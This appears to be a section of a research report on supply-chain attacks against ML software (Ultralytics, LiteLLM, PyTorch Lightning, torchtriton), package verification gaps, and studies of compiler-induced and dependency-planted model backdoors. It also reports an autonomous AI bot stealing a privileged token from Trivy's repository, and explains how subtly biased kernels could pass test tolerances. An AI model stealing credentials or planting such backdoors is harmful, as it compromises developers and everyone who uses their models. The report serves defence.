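In December 2024, attackers broke into Ultralytics, which makes a popular package for training and running image-recognition models, and published malware. According to Vumetric's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024), the package had almost 60 million downloads, and the attackers got into its build system through a publicly known type of script injection. In a script injection, a workflow copies text that an outsider controls, such as a branch name, into a command, and the build system runs that text as part of the command.

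The attacker used this access to poison the build cache, where CI keeps files so that it doesn't have to download or rebuild them every time. The release workflow loaded the poisoned files and put malicious code into the package. As in the SolarWinds attack, the source code itself contained no malicious code.

The first malicious version, 8.3.41, came out on 4 December and downloaded XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. Users soon noticed. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) describes one report that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub and another that processors were running at 100%. Malware that copied a few keys and then stopped would not have kept processors this busy.

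PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) found that the attacker who compromised Ultralytics had not used any flaw in PyPI itself. Signed records of where each package was built showed that the first malicious releases had come through Ultralytics' normal workflow, so investigators knew to look for the problem in the source code or the build. The second round of malicious releases had no such records and no matching activity in the repository, because the attacker had uploaded them with an old PyPI token.

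Ultralytics may not have needed that token any more. It had adopted Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI gives an approved workflow a short-lived credential. But PyPI lets projects keep their old tokens because Trusted Publishing doesn't work on every platform, and nobody had revoked this one. PyPI has since considered how to identify tokens that a project no longer uses, so that the project can revoke them.

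The attacker published four malicious versions of the Ultralytics package in all. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) estimates that they were available for more than 12 hours. The victims were fairly lucky that the payload was a cryptominer, since the attacker could have stolen their keys instead.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program call models from many companies through one interface. No frontier training run needs it, but criminals compromised it twice in 2026, and both attacks show how far an attack can spread from one stolen credential. The attacks also matter to training because an engineer might install LiteLLM on a machine that holds keys to a training cluster.

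The first attack began with Trivy, Aqua Security's tool for scanning software for known flaws, which many projects run in their CI. In late February 2026, an autonomous AI bot called hackerbot-claw stole a privileged GitHub token from Trivy's repository, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026). The bot got in through a badly configured workflow for pull requests.

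Aqua disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials over several days rather than all at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that Aqua later said the attacker could have used a token that still worked to copy the replacements. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP released a version of Trivy that stole credentials from any system that ran it.

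LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in its CI without pinning the version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who lead the company, identify two further weaknesses in *Security Townhall Updates*. All the CI steps shared one environment, which contained long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and Docker, a system for distributing software in containers. Trivy could therefore read these credentials, although it didn't need them. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's build system.

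LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes malware that looked for SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and sent them to a web address resembling the company's own. In the first infected version, the malware ran only after a program loaded part of LiteLLM. The second included a file that Python runs automatically when it starts, so installing that version was enough to trigger the malware, as Willison (2026) pointed out.

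Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, was the first to warn about the malware, after it severely disrupted his own computer. Freund found the xz backdoor by a similar accident. Sonatype, a software security company, says its automated tools blocked the malicious versions within seconds, but that protected only users of those tools.

LiteLLM says the compromised packages were available for about 40 minutes, while Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) says at least two hours. Sonatype also puts LiteLLM's downloads at three million a day. That rate amounts to about 83,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 250,000 in two hours, though many of those would have been older, safe versions. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because it pinned its dependencies.

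In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon Web Services, Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A domain's presence in the archive doesn't prove that anyone broke into the company. But within about a month, a theft from one scanner's repository had exposed credentials linked to thousands of companies.

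### LiteLLM's second compromise

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. *April Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes separate environments for different CI stages, so that a compromised scanner could no longer reach everything. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* (2026), the company also adopted Trusted Publishing, signed its Docker images, and allowed only one account, tied to a particular laptop in its office, to publish releases. An attacker still published a malicious version of LiteLLM on 21 October.

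*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces this attack to a mistake in May. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), someone accidentally put a file containing a master key into a public repository on 27 May. The key opened LiteLLM's Agent Platform, a system for running AI agents. The team soon noticed, removed the file, and marked the keys in it for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

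An attacker used that key on 10 October, 136 days after the leak. The Agent Platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could open pull requests. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository, although it should have had few permissions. The attacker used it to run CI jobs that stole two engineers' tokens.

Earlier in the week of 21 October, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule to ship fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker switched off the protections on the code and changed the release workflow to take its source from "Berri-AI/litellm", a copy whose name differed from the real "BerriAI/litellm" by one hyphen. The attacker then used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. LiteLLM acknowledges in its incident reports that its own pipeline then built,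 signed and published the malware.

Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack 27 minutes after the package reached PyPI. PyPI quarantined the package 77 minutes later. In that time people downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times, according to figures from the security company Wiz cited in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

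The download figures also give a rough idea of how much pinning helped. Socket, another security company, puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week. At that average rate, users would have downloaded all versions of the package about 237,000 times in the 104 minutes before the quarantine. By this estimate, the malicious version accounted for about a fifth of downloads, though the true fraction could be quite different because downloads vary over the day. Many of the other downloads probably came from systems that had pinned an older version.

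On the day of the attack, LiteLLM suspected that the attacker had got in through a recently patched flaw and found the tokens in its logs. Jensen and Wang corrected this explanation two days later. Early accounts of a compromise often change, which makes newer cases hard to classify.

### Compromised packages closer to training

PyTorch Lightning is used much more directly in training than LiteLLM. It handles routine parts of training with PyTorch, such as looping over the data and saving copies of the model. On 30 April 2026 attackers published two malicious versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) attributes the attack to a compromised publisher account and reports that the malware stole developers' credentials and published infected versions of packages.

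On 12 May, the Lightning team's advisory in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026) still described the root cause of the compromise as under investigation. The attackers may have stolen an account without touching the project's CI. Frontier developers tend to write their own training loops, so the compromise was probably a greater danger to universities and smaller companies.

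On 11 May attackers also published a malicious version of mistralai, the Python package for calling models from the French company Mistral. It was part of a campaign that affected more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript package index. Like LiteLLM, mistralai is useful to people who work with models but is not used in an ordinary training step.

The table compares the main cases. A dash means that the detail lacks confirmation.

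| Case | Way in | Access gained | Malicious release available for | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 2023 (research only) | Typo fix, then a job on self-hosted runners | Code repositories, GitHub releases and cloud storage | Never published | The researchers reported it |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Script injection and a poisoned cache, then an old token | Publishing to PyPI | Over 12 hours | Code differed from GitHub; processors ran at 100% |
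| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Compromised Trivy scanner | Publishing to PyPI | 40 minutes to at least 2 hours | Malware disrupted a user's computer |
| PyTorch Lightning, April 2026 | Publisher's account, according to Sonatype | Publishing to PyPI | — | — |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Master key that nobody had revoked | Every repository and the release process | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI; 2 hours 34 minutes on Docker | An outside researcher reported it |

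The malware in the published packages stole credentials or computing power. Victims can notice such theft much sooner than they would notice altered arithmetic. Nobody has reported that the malware changed what a model learned.

### Which defences would have worked?

If PyTorch had required approval for all outside contributors in 2023, the researchers' second pull request would have had to wait for a maintainer. This would have stopped them only if the maintainer had read the workflow changes before allowing the workflow to run. An overworked reviewer might approve it just to clear the queue. Willison suggested that GitHub could make the consequences of approval more obvious.

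Requiring approval for outsiders' workflows might not have protected Ultralytics, because GitHub's rule did not cover every kind of workflow. PyPI specifically warns projects about the `pull_request_target` trigger, which can run a workflow with the main project's permissions when a stranger opens a pull request. Requiring approval would not have stopped either attack on LiteLLM, because the attackers already had valid credentials.

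Disposable runners, which a project creates for one job and then destroys, would have made the PyTorch attack much harder, because the researchers' program could not have stayed on a machine until a job with better permissions ran. But a new machine doesn't help if it loads files from a poisoned cache, as the Ultralytics release workflow did. A release build therefore needs both a clean machine and clean inputs. This makes the build slower, but the delay matters little because a project makes a release only every few weeks.

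Short-lived credentials would probably have prevented LiteLLM's March compromise, in which the attackers stole a PyPI token from one system and used it from another. They would also have prevented the second round of Ultralytics releases. They are less useful against an attacker who is still inside the system. The first token that Khan and Stawinski copied was temporary, but if it had expired, they could have waited for another. In October, LiteLLM's attacker did not need to steal a publishing credential, because the altered workflow could obtain a valid one from PyPI.

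If LiteLLM had kept its release system separate from its tests in March, Trivy could not have read the publishing keys. The company separated the two afterwards, but in October the owner's token let the attacker change the release system itself. The laptop rule might have stopped the release if it had still been in force, but an attacker with the owner's permissions might have been able to switch it off first. A safer arrangement would require a second person to approve any change to the release process, with no exception for owners.

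LiteLLM could also have avoided the malicious Trivy by pinning an older version by its checksum, so that nobody could replace the file undetected. After March it planned to do this and to wait before installing new versions of its tools. Users can protect themselves in the same way. A developer that waited two days before installing any new release would probably have avoided all the malicious LiteLLM versions and had a good chance of avoiding the Ultralytics ones.

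The easiest missed defence was to revoke old keys promptly. Ultralytics left active a token that it probably no longer used, Aqua replaced its credentials too slowly after a known break-in, and LiteLLM forgot a key that it had already marked for revocation. Fixing these failures required no new security tool. PyTorch is more exposed to this mistake than a small package because it has more bots, cloud accounts and runners whose keys someone has to track.

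## Can users verify the packages they install?

Anyone who installs PyTorch 2.15.0 from PyPI can confirm that the download matches the file on the index, but not which source code went into that file or which machine compiled it, because PyPI has no signed record of either for the release. PyPI also lacks these records for Triton and for jaxlib, the compiled part of JAX.

### From release branch to installed wheel

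A PyTorch release begins with a branch cut. Once the main code contains most of the planned features, the primary release engineer copies it into a separate branch, according to PyTorch's *RELEASE.md*. For version 2.14, PyTorch scheduled the branch cut for the week of 10 August 2026 and the release for 2 September. That left about three weeks for testing and late fixes, a week less than first planned.

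A late fix usually enters the release branch as a cherry-pick, a copy of a change that the main code already has. PyTorch's instructions, which Safety CLI reprints, require the release engineering team to review each copy, even though a maintainer has already approved the original. If the maintainers later undo the original, they must undo the copy too. An attacker who tries to add code at this stage faces two reviews, but the second doesn't cover the thousands of commits already in the main code when the engineer created the branch.

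Patch releases leave less time for outside testing. For version 2.12.1, PyTorch accepted only low-risk fixes and planned to have all release candidates ready on 15 June 2026, two days before the release. Testers get candidates from PyTorch's own test index. PyTorch's download instructions show that the final candidate for version 2.13 was already numbered 2.13.0, so anyone who kept a copy could compare its contents with the published release.

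Under PyTorch's 2025 security policy, release builds run on new cloud machines. The Linux builds depend on container images from manylinux, a separate project that provides a common base so that one wheel works on most Linux distributions. PyTorch's *Dropping Python 3.13t (free-threaded) support in nightlies* (2026) reports that PyTorch could no longer build wheels for an experimental variant of Python 3.13 after the manylinux maintainers removed it from their images on 7 May. Someone who tampered with those images might be able to alter PyTorch's wheels without touching its repository.

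PyTorch 2.15.0 comes as 28 wheels totalling 9.0 GB, one for each combination of four platforms and seven Python builds. A wheel for Linux on Intel or AMD processors is about 539 MB. PyTorch's build instructions for Linux copy a version of Intel's MKL, a closed-source maths library, directly into PyTorch's own files. Nvidia's libraries, such as NCCL and cuDNN, have generally come as separate packages that pip downloads at the same time.

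Users who install PyTorch's binaries supply only the Nvidia driver. A reply in the forum thread *May I ask when CUDA 13.0 is expected to be released* explains that the binaries include all the CUDA libraries they need at run time and ignore any CUDA toolkit already on the machine. A company that has checked its own copy of CUDA will therefore still run the copy that comes with PyTorch.

PyTorch publishes each release on PyPI and on its own index, download.pytorch.org. Builds for CUDA versions other than PyPI's default are only on PyTorch's index, as PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)* shows. The nightly builds, which PyTorch makes automatically from the newest code, are also only on that index.

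PyPI doesn't let a project replace a file after uploading it. But PyTorch controls the storage behind its own package index, so an intruder with access to that storage might be able to replace a file. The researchers who broke into PyTorch's build system in 2023 confirmed that they could write to the storage.

### The torchtriton attack

In December 2022, an attacker registered the name torchtriton on PyPI and uploaded a malicious package under it. PyTorch's nightly builds for Linux required a package with the same name, which PyTorch kept only on its own index. Pip can search two indexes at once, and when it found torchtriton on both, it gave precedence to PyPI. This technique, called dependency confusion, doesn't require the attacker to steal an account or break into anything.

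Anyone who used pip to install a Linux nightly build between 25 and 30 December got the attacker's package, according to PyTorch. The stable releases were not affected. The attacker had added a program to the package that collected:

- the machine's name, the username, the current folder and the addresses of the DNS servers, which look up internet addresses
- environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys
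- the files that list the machine's user accounts and known network addresses
- the user's Git settings and SSH keys
- the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder

The program skipped any file of 99,999 bytes or more, so it could not have taken a large model's weights, but SSH keys are far smaller. It sent the data out inside encrypted DNS queries. Many networks allow DNS traffic even when they block other connections.

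The malware in torchtriton ran only when a program imported triton, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed the package may have escaped it. PyTorch's notice does not give the number of downloads or victims. Wiz (2022) reports that the package's creator later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Victims could not verify the deletion, so the safe course was to replace every key the malware could have read.

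PyTorch learned of the attack at about 4:40 pm GMT on Friday 30 December. It removed the affected nightly builds from its index, switched to a dependency called pytorch-triton, and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack. It also asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and transfer ownership of the torchtriton name.

A dummy package protects only one name. If PyTorch adds another package to its index and the name is free on PyPI, an attacker could try again against anyone whose pip searches both indexes. Changing the install command is a more general defence. The command that PyTorch gave for the CUDA 12.6 build of version 2.14 points pip only to PyTorch's index, so pip doesn't search PyPI unless the user has configured it to.

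PyTorch has also been testing wheel variants, in which plugins detect the user's chip and select a matching wheel. Version 2.9 extended the experiment to AMD and Intel GPUs, according to the PyTorch Foundation. If wheel variants let more users install everything from one index, they will reduce the risk of dependency confusion, but users will also have to trust the plugins' code during installation.

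### What each check can show

Package security relies on several checks that are easy to confuse. Passing one of them says little about the attacks in the last column.

| Check | Question it settles | Attack it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Is this exactly the file I expected? | The expected file was already harmful |
| Signature | Did someone with this key sign the file? | Someone stole the key, or the signer didn't notice harmful code |
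| Trusted Publishing | Did the upload come from a workflow the project approved? | An intruder controls the workflow |
| Publish attestation | Which workflow published the file? | An intruder controls the workflow, or the file came from a compromised machine elsewhere |
| SLSA provenance | Which source and build system produced the file? | The source is harmful, or an intruder controls the build system |
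| Reproducible build | Does this source produce this file? | The source is harmful, or every builder uses the same compromised compiler |

A checksum is a short number computed from every byte of a file. PyPI publishes a SHA-256 checksum for each wheel, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same checksum. An engineer can record the checksum of a wheel that the team has tested and tell pip to reject anything else. Copying the checksum from PyPI when downloading is much less useful, since PyPI also publishes a correct checksum for a malicious upload. A recorded checksum of the genuine torchtriton would have stopped the 2022 attack, but few users of nightly builds would have had one, because they install those builds to get the newest code.

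With traditional signatures, a maintainer has to guard a private key for years, and users have to find out whose key to trust. PyPI's newer system uses Sigstore, a free signing service. The release workflow proves its identity to the service, signs the file with a short-lived key, and adds an entry to a public log. According to Sigstore, this means maintainers have no long-term key to lose.

Trusted Publishing uses the same kind of identity check to control uploads. GitHub gives the workflow a secret credential that identifies its repository, and PyPI checks this against the project's settings before issuing an upload token. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that PyPI can't show users the credential, partly because it could reveal personal information. Trusted Publishing therefore makes it harder to upload a fake package but gives users no evidence they can check.

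A publish attestation is a signature that ties a file's checksum to the workflow that published it. PyPI's specification leaves the message empty because the useful information is the signer's identity. When PyPI (2024) introduced attestations, it added a page where users could view them and an interface that let installers retrieve them automatically. deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* notes that users can check both that a release came through a Trusted Publisher and which one.

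However, the publishing workflow may not have built the file. In April 2024, a developer designing the feature for PyPI's publishing tool warned on GitHub that an attestation from the upload step isn't necessarily "build provenance". A workflow can download a wheel that another machine compiled, sign it and publish it, and the signature will be valid even if an intruder controlled the other machine.

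SLSA provenance is a fuller record that covers the source and the build. SLSA's build levels grade how far users can rely on it. Level 1 requires only that the record exists. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key away from build commands. The isolation rule covers shared caches, so a level 3 build should have blocked the poisoned cache that attackers used against Ultralytics.

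No level protects a project once an attacker controls its release instructions, as happened to LiteLLM in October 2026. The malware's signature correctly identified LiteLLM's own pipeline, so users who checked only the signature would have accepted the package.

PyPI's documentation suggests watching for changes in a project's attested publisher. This check would not have helped with LiteLLM, because the publisher stayed the same. A stricter rule, rejecting any new release that lacks an attestation when earlier ones had them, would have caught the second round of malicious Ultralytics releases.

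Users also have to know which publisher to expect. The package frxlib has the same short description on PyPI as jaxlib, "support library for JAX". PyPI shows an attestation for frxlib from the repository fractalyze/jax, whereas the official project is at jax-ml/jax. Nothing suggests that frxlib is malicious, and its different name makes a mix-up less likely. But an installer that accepted any valid attestation would also accept a malicious copy of JAX that had one.

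Reproducible builds let users check a package without trusting a single build machine. Two people compile the same source with the same tools and compare the results bit for bit. If an attacker had a hypothetical 1% chance of compromising each builder, and the two chances were independent, the chance of compromising both would be 0.01%. But if both builders download the same compiler, a harmful version of it could make them produce identical harmful packages.

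The source that builders use also matters. Part of the xz backdoor was only in the download package. Someone who built xz from that package could have reproduced the backdoor exactly, while someone who built it from the repository would have got a different library, which would have been a warning.

### Which packages have attestations?

PyPI's November 2026 pages cover three packages, none of which had attestations for its current release. The dates in the table are the dates of those pages.

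| Package | Release | Date | Files and total size | Trusted Publishing | Attestations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 2.15.0 | 10 November | 28 wheels, 9.0 GB | No | None |
| Triton | 3.9.0 | 7 November | 8 wheels, 2.2 GB | No | None |
| jaxlib | 0.12.1 | 27 November | 22 wheels, 1.6 GB | Yes | None |

The verification status of NCCL, DeepSpeed and FlashAttention is unconfirmed. PyPI's *NVIDIA Collective Communication Library (NCCL) Runtime* lists only compiled wheels, so users who want to compare Nvidia's package with its source must get the source from GitHub. Modal, a cloud company, funds the hardware for DeepSpeed's GPU tests, according to PyPI's *DeepSpeed library*. A provenance record would show whether any of those machines also build the releases.

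PyTorch may have had a good reason to avoid Trusted Publishing. Its 2025 security policy includes a manual publishing step, so an intruder in its GitHub workflows could not simply request an upload token from PyPI, as LiteLLM's attacker did. But users have to trust whoever performs that step, and they can't check the work. PyTorch could keep the manual upload and still have its build machines sign a record of each wheel, then publish those records on its own site.

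Without such a record, users have little evidence to check. PyPI lists Python 3.11.11 for the uploads of Triton's Intel and AMD wheels and Python 3.11.17 for its ARM wheels, which suggests that separate machines or jobs uploaded them. This is weak evidence because the uploading program supplies the version number, and an attacker could fake it.

jaxlib is closer to having attestations, since it already uses Trusted Publishing. PyPI's official publishing tool for GitHub can create them automatically. For projects that upload files with the program twine, PyPI's *Producing attestations* describes an option that includes them. The JAX organisation has already attached one to jax-ai-stack, whose October 2025 source package is only 8.6 kB. If Google compiles jaxlib on internal machines, though, an attestation from the upload workflow would reveal nothing about those machines.

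Just over 5% of the 360 most popular projects on PyPI had attestations when PyPI launched them in November 2024, according to Sigstore, but that figure is now two years old. A year after the launch, PyPI (2025) began testing Trusted Publishing for organisations that run their own GitLab servers, which could make it practical for companies that don't build their packages on GitHub.

According to the notice on PyPI's PyTorch page, the index is "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them". Volunteers and staff remove malicious packages when they find them, but users who need more assurance have to check the packages themselves.

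### Why GPU packages are hard to rebuild

None of the six packages has a confirmed bit-for-bit rebuild. The cost of compiling is not the main obstacle to rebuilding PyTorch. According to PyPI's page for version 2.15.0, a first build takes an estimated 30 to 60 minutes and at least 10 GB of disk space. At that rate, one machine could build all 28 wheels in 14 to 28 hours. The official GPU builds probably take longer, but even if they took ten times as long, the expense would be trivial for a frontier developer.

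Getting an identical file is much harder, because small differences in the tools change the machine code. The build instructions accept any version of the gcc compiler from 11.3.0 onwards, and two versions can translate the same line differently. Compilers may also record the time or a folder name in the file. To repeat an old build, an engineer would need the same container image, which the manylinux maintainers may have changed since.

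PyTorch's build system saves its settings after the first build, and changing the corresponding environment variables later has no effect on most of them. Two engineers could therefore run the same commands and get different wheels because one was working in a folder left over from an earlier build. An engineer who knows about this can avoid it by starting from an empty folder.

Each GPU wheel also contains code for several generations of chips. The CUDA 13 builds that PyTorch describes cover six targets, from Nvidia's Turing to its Blackwell chips, so a single kernel may appear in six compiled versions. A developer who compiles PyTorch for one cluster normally wants only one or two of these targets, which makes the build smaller and faster. The resulting checksum can't match the official wheel's, even if the source is identical. Builds for other CUDA versions and for AMD and Intel GPUs would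 each need their own comparison.

Nvidia's closed libraries and compiler limit what any rebuild can prove. Anyone rebuilding a package has to download the same Nvidia binaries as everyone else, so a matching checksum for those files would confirm only that both builds used Nvidia's version.

A partial comparison is much easier and would catch some real attacks. A wheel is a kind of zip archive, and most of PyTorch's Python files are plain text. A script could compare them with the source code for the same release and list every file that has no counterpart there, though generated files would cause some false alarms. In the torchtriton attack, for example, the malware was an extra file in the triton/runtime folder, and PyTorch's own test for victims looked for that file. The method would not reveal changes inside the large compiled libraries, which is where an attacker would alter a kernel.

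Developers who compile their own PyTorch avoid a tampered official wheel because they never install it. To discover the tampering and warn everyone else, they would need their builds to match untampered official wheels exactly, so that they could recognize a mismatch as suspicious.

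## Would reviewers catch a harmful change in numerical code?

A package can have a valid signature and a complete build record and still contain a harmful change that a maintainer approved. Reviewers would probably notice a change that made a kernel plainly wrong, but they would be much less likely to notice one that made it slightly wrong, or wrong only for rare inputs, because even correct kernels produce slightly different results and tests have to allow for that.

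### Why correct kernels disagree

Large models do much of their arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties gives 256. The order of addition therefore matters:

$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 \qquad\qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258$$

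The computer followed the rounding rule at every step in both cases. GPU kernels usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes such differences smaller. But two good kernels that add the same numbers in different orders still often give results that differ in the last digit.

A test that demanded identical results would reject many good kernels, so most tests accept any result that is close enough. PyTorch's *torch.testing* gives this rule for its standard comparison function:

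$$|\text{actual} - \text{expected}| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol} \cdot |\text{expected}|$$

*rtol* is a relative allowance, and *atol* is an absolute allowance that matters mainly for numbers near zero. The bfloat16 defaults are 0.016 for *rtol* and 0.00001 for *atol*, so if the right answer is 100, a kernel may return anything within about 1.6 of it.

Suppose someone altered a kernel so that its results were always 1% too small. It would return 99 instead of 100 and still pass. Random errors of that size do less harm because they go in both directions and mostly cancel out. If a program adds 10,000 results of 100, random errors of plus or minus 1 typically leave the total of a million wrong by about 100, or 0.01%. The altered kernel would leave it wrong by 10,000, or 1%. Errors can also compound from layer to layer. If each of 100 layers in a simple network passed back a gradient 1% too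 small, the gradient at the far end would be only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its correct size.

Even so, this attack would probably do little damage. Because Adam scales its steps by past gradients, an error that shrinks every gradient by the same factor mostly cancels out. An attacker would need a bias that favoured some weights or inputs over others. That is harder to design, but it would pass the test as long as each number stayed within the tolerance.

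Nobody seems to know exactly why PyTorch uses these tolerances. The programmer drisspg (2025) calculated that the bfloat16 tolerance is about 4.1 times the largest relative error that a single rounding can cause, and that the tolerance for 32-bit numbers is 21.8 times the largest such error. Some slack is reasonable because a kernel rounds many times, but drisspg looked for an explanation of the exact values and found none.

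Other projects may allow far more error. In a copy of a DeepSpeed test file on a site run by Qodo, the bfloat16 tolerances are 0.48 and 0.032, so a result of 52 would pass when the right answer is 100. Individual tests can set stricter limits, and DeepSpeed may have changed the file since. DeepSeek does better for some of its kernels by making two versions match bit for bit, so the comparison needs no tolerance.

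### Innocent-looking code in a dependency

An attacker may be able to weaken a model without changing a kernel. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025), consider an attacker who can contribute code to a package that an AI service depends on. The service's operators already watch for suspicious system calls and strange network traffic, so the attacker avoids both and tries to weaken the model instead.

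The attack works because Python packages in the same program share memory and can change each other's variables. As a harmless demonstration, the researchers wrote a dependency that sets PyTorch's value of pi to 3. Any program that imports the dependency gets the wrong pi, whichever package it imports first.

In a more harmful example, the dependency makes an image library use a weaker method of shrinking pictures when a program specifies a safe one. This makes the model easier to fool with specially prepared images. The change is a single assignment, and a reviewer who had never heard of such attacks would have little reason to object. Another example replaces a standard function with one labelled "better" in a comment, which disables a defence against people who try to copy the model.

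The paper contains short code samples but doesn't measure how often the attacks succeed or how much they weaken a model. All the examples act on models that have already been trained. The same access should let a dependency replace PyTorch's optimizer during training, since Python protects that code no better, but the researchers didn't test this.

A program can't reliably check itself for this kind of tampering, because a dependency that can replace any function can also replace the one that does the checking. Gao and colleagues recommend searching the source code of every direct and indirect dependency for attempts to change other packages' variables, then having someone who understands attacks on models judge the results. This could be a lot of work, because Hugging Face's Transformers library had 305 dependencies when they counted, compared with 14 for requests, a popular package for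 web connections.

The researchers also measured how often contributors to 50 popular AI projects on GitHub discussed defences against supply-chain attacks. One language model filtered 549,635 issues and pull requests, and a stronger model classified what remained. Two researchers checked a sample of 200 by hand. By their judgement, the method found 97.8% of the relevant discussions, though about a fifth of what it flagged was irrelevant.

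It flagged 1,668 of PyTorch's 119,366 issues and pull requests (1.40%), compared with 1.83% for TensorFlow and 4.31% for PyTorch Lightning. Rates for fifty popular Linux projects fell in a similar range, so AI projects are not unusually careless.

These percentages are a weak measure of how well code is reviewed. A framework that receives thousands of reports about missing features will have a lower percentage without being any less secure. Many of the flagged discussions were about other topics, such as pinning versions to get reproducible results.

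PyTorch's maintainers merged 64% of the security-related pull requests they closed, whereas most of the other projects merged about 75% to 90%. Two of the rejected requests would have made fsspec and NetworkX optional. Both packages are among the six small ones that every PyTorch installation requires. A maintainer replied that fsspec wasn't large and that removing it didn't seem to add much value.

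### Backdoors from compilers

A compiler rewrites a model's arithmetic before the chip runs it. It might replace "add 0.3, then subtract 0.1" with "add 0.2", which is mathematically equal but can round differently. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can exploit these differences using unaltered, official versions of three compilers, including PyTorch's. The attacker publishes a model and waits for someone to download and compile it.

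They first measured how much compilation changed the outputs of ordinary models. Every difference was smaller than one millionth, so all would pass PyTorch's default test for 32-bit numbers on its absolute allowance alone. After compilation, the models still put each of 100 randomly chosen inputs in the same category as before.

The researchers then built image models in which such tiny differences mattered. A small pattern added to an image, called a trigger, pushes certain values inside the original model to just below a threshold. Rounding in the compiled model carries them just above it, and the rest of the network has learned to respond with the attacker's chosen label. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, it worked every time on all six models tested, and the models classified normal images as before.

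Chen and colleagues also searched 100 popular Hugging Face models for inputs that a model classified differently after compilation, and found them for 31 models. These "natural triggers" are less alarming than they sound, because nobody planted them and the search began with inputs for which the model's top two answers were almost tied.

A frontier developer that trains from scratch is not exposed to the main attack, because it doesn't download the model from an untrusted source. But the experiment is still a concern for anyone who relies on numerical tolerances in tests, because a difference far too small to fail a test changed a model's answer.

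Other attacks assume different kinds of access. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes ImpNet, an attack in which the attacker has compromised the compiler. The compiler adds a hidden branch to the finished model, so an audit of the source code finds nothing. In *(A)iSpy* (2026), the victim only has to install a malicious add-on advertised as making PyTorch or a similar framework faster. Such add-ons can supply their own kernels and rewrite a model's sequence of operations.

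*One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) is the closest of these to training. It considers a compromised library that influences the random numbers used during a run. These numbers determine the order of the training data, the starting weights, and which parts of the model are temporarily switched off in a technique called dropout. An attacker could use this to make the model worse or to weaken its privacy and fairness. Engineers would have trouble noticing the attack from the results, since one shuffled order of the data looks much like another.

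A dash means that the detail lacks confirmation.

| Work | What the attacker controls | Stage attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | One Python dependency | Finished models |
| Chen and colleagues | The model, but not the compiler | Finished models |
| ImpNet | The compiler | Finished models |
| *(A)iSpy* | An add-on to the software that runs models | — |
| *One RNG to Rule Them All* | A library that can influence random numbers | Training |

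None of this work shows that someone could give a large language model a chosen behaviour during training by altering a shared kernel. Sabotage has happened inside at least one company. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had dismissed an intern for sabotaging an AI project. As an insider, the intern didn't need to get anything past the reviewers of a public project.

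### How long honest mistakes stay hidden

Accidental bugs are more direct evidence about review, because maintainers had accepted the code that contained them. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 confirmed bugs that made PyTorch's compiler give wrong results without any warning. Of the 296 issues that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority in the year to April 2025, 57 (19%) were bugs of this kind, almost as many as were compiler crashes. One such bug stopped OLMo, an open language model, from converging in training.

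The most common type, about a fifth of the 116 bugs, involved operations that change an array in place. The compiler typically lost track of which arrays shared memory, so it could miss that a change to one also changed another. A reviewer can easily overlook this mistake because it depends on how distant parts of the compiler interact. Five leading automated tools for testing compilers together caught only 33.8% of the bugs in the researchers' benchmark.

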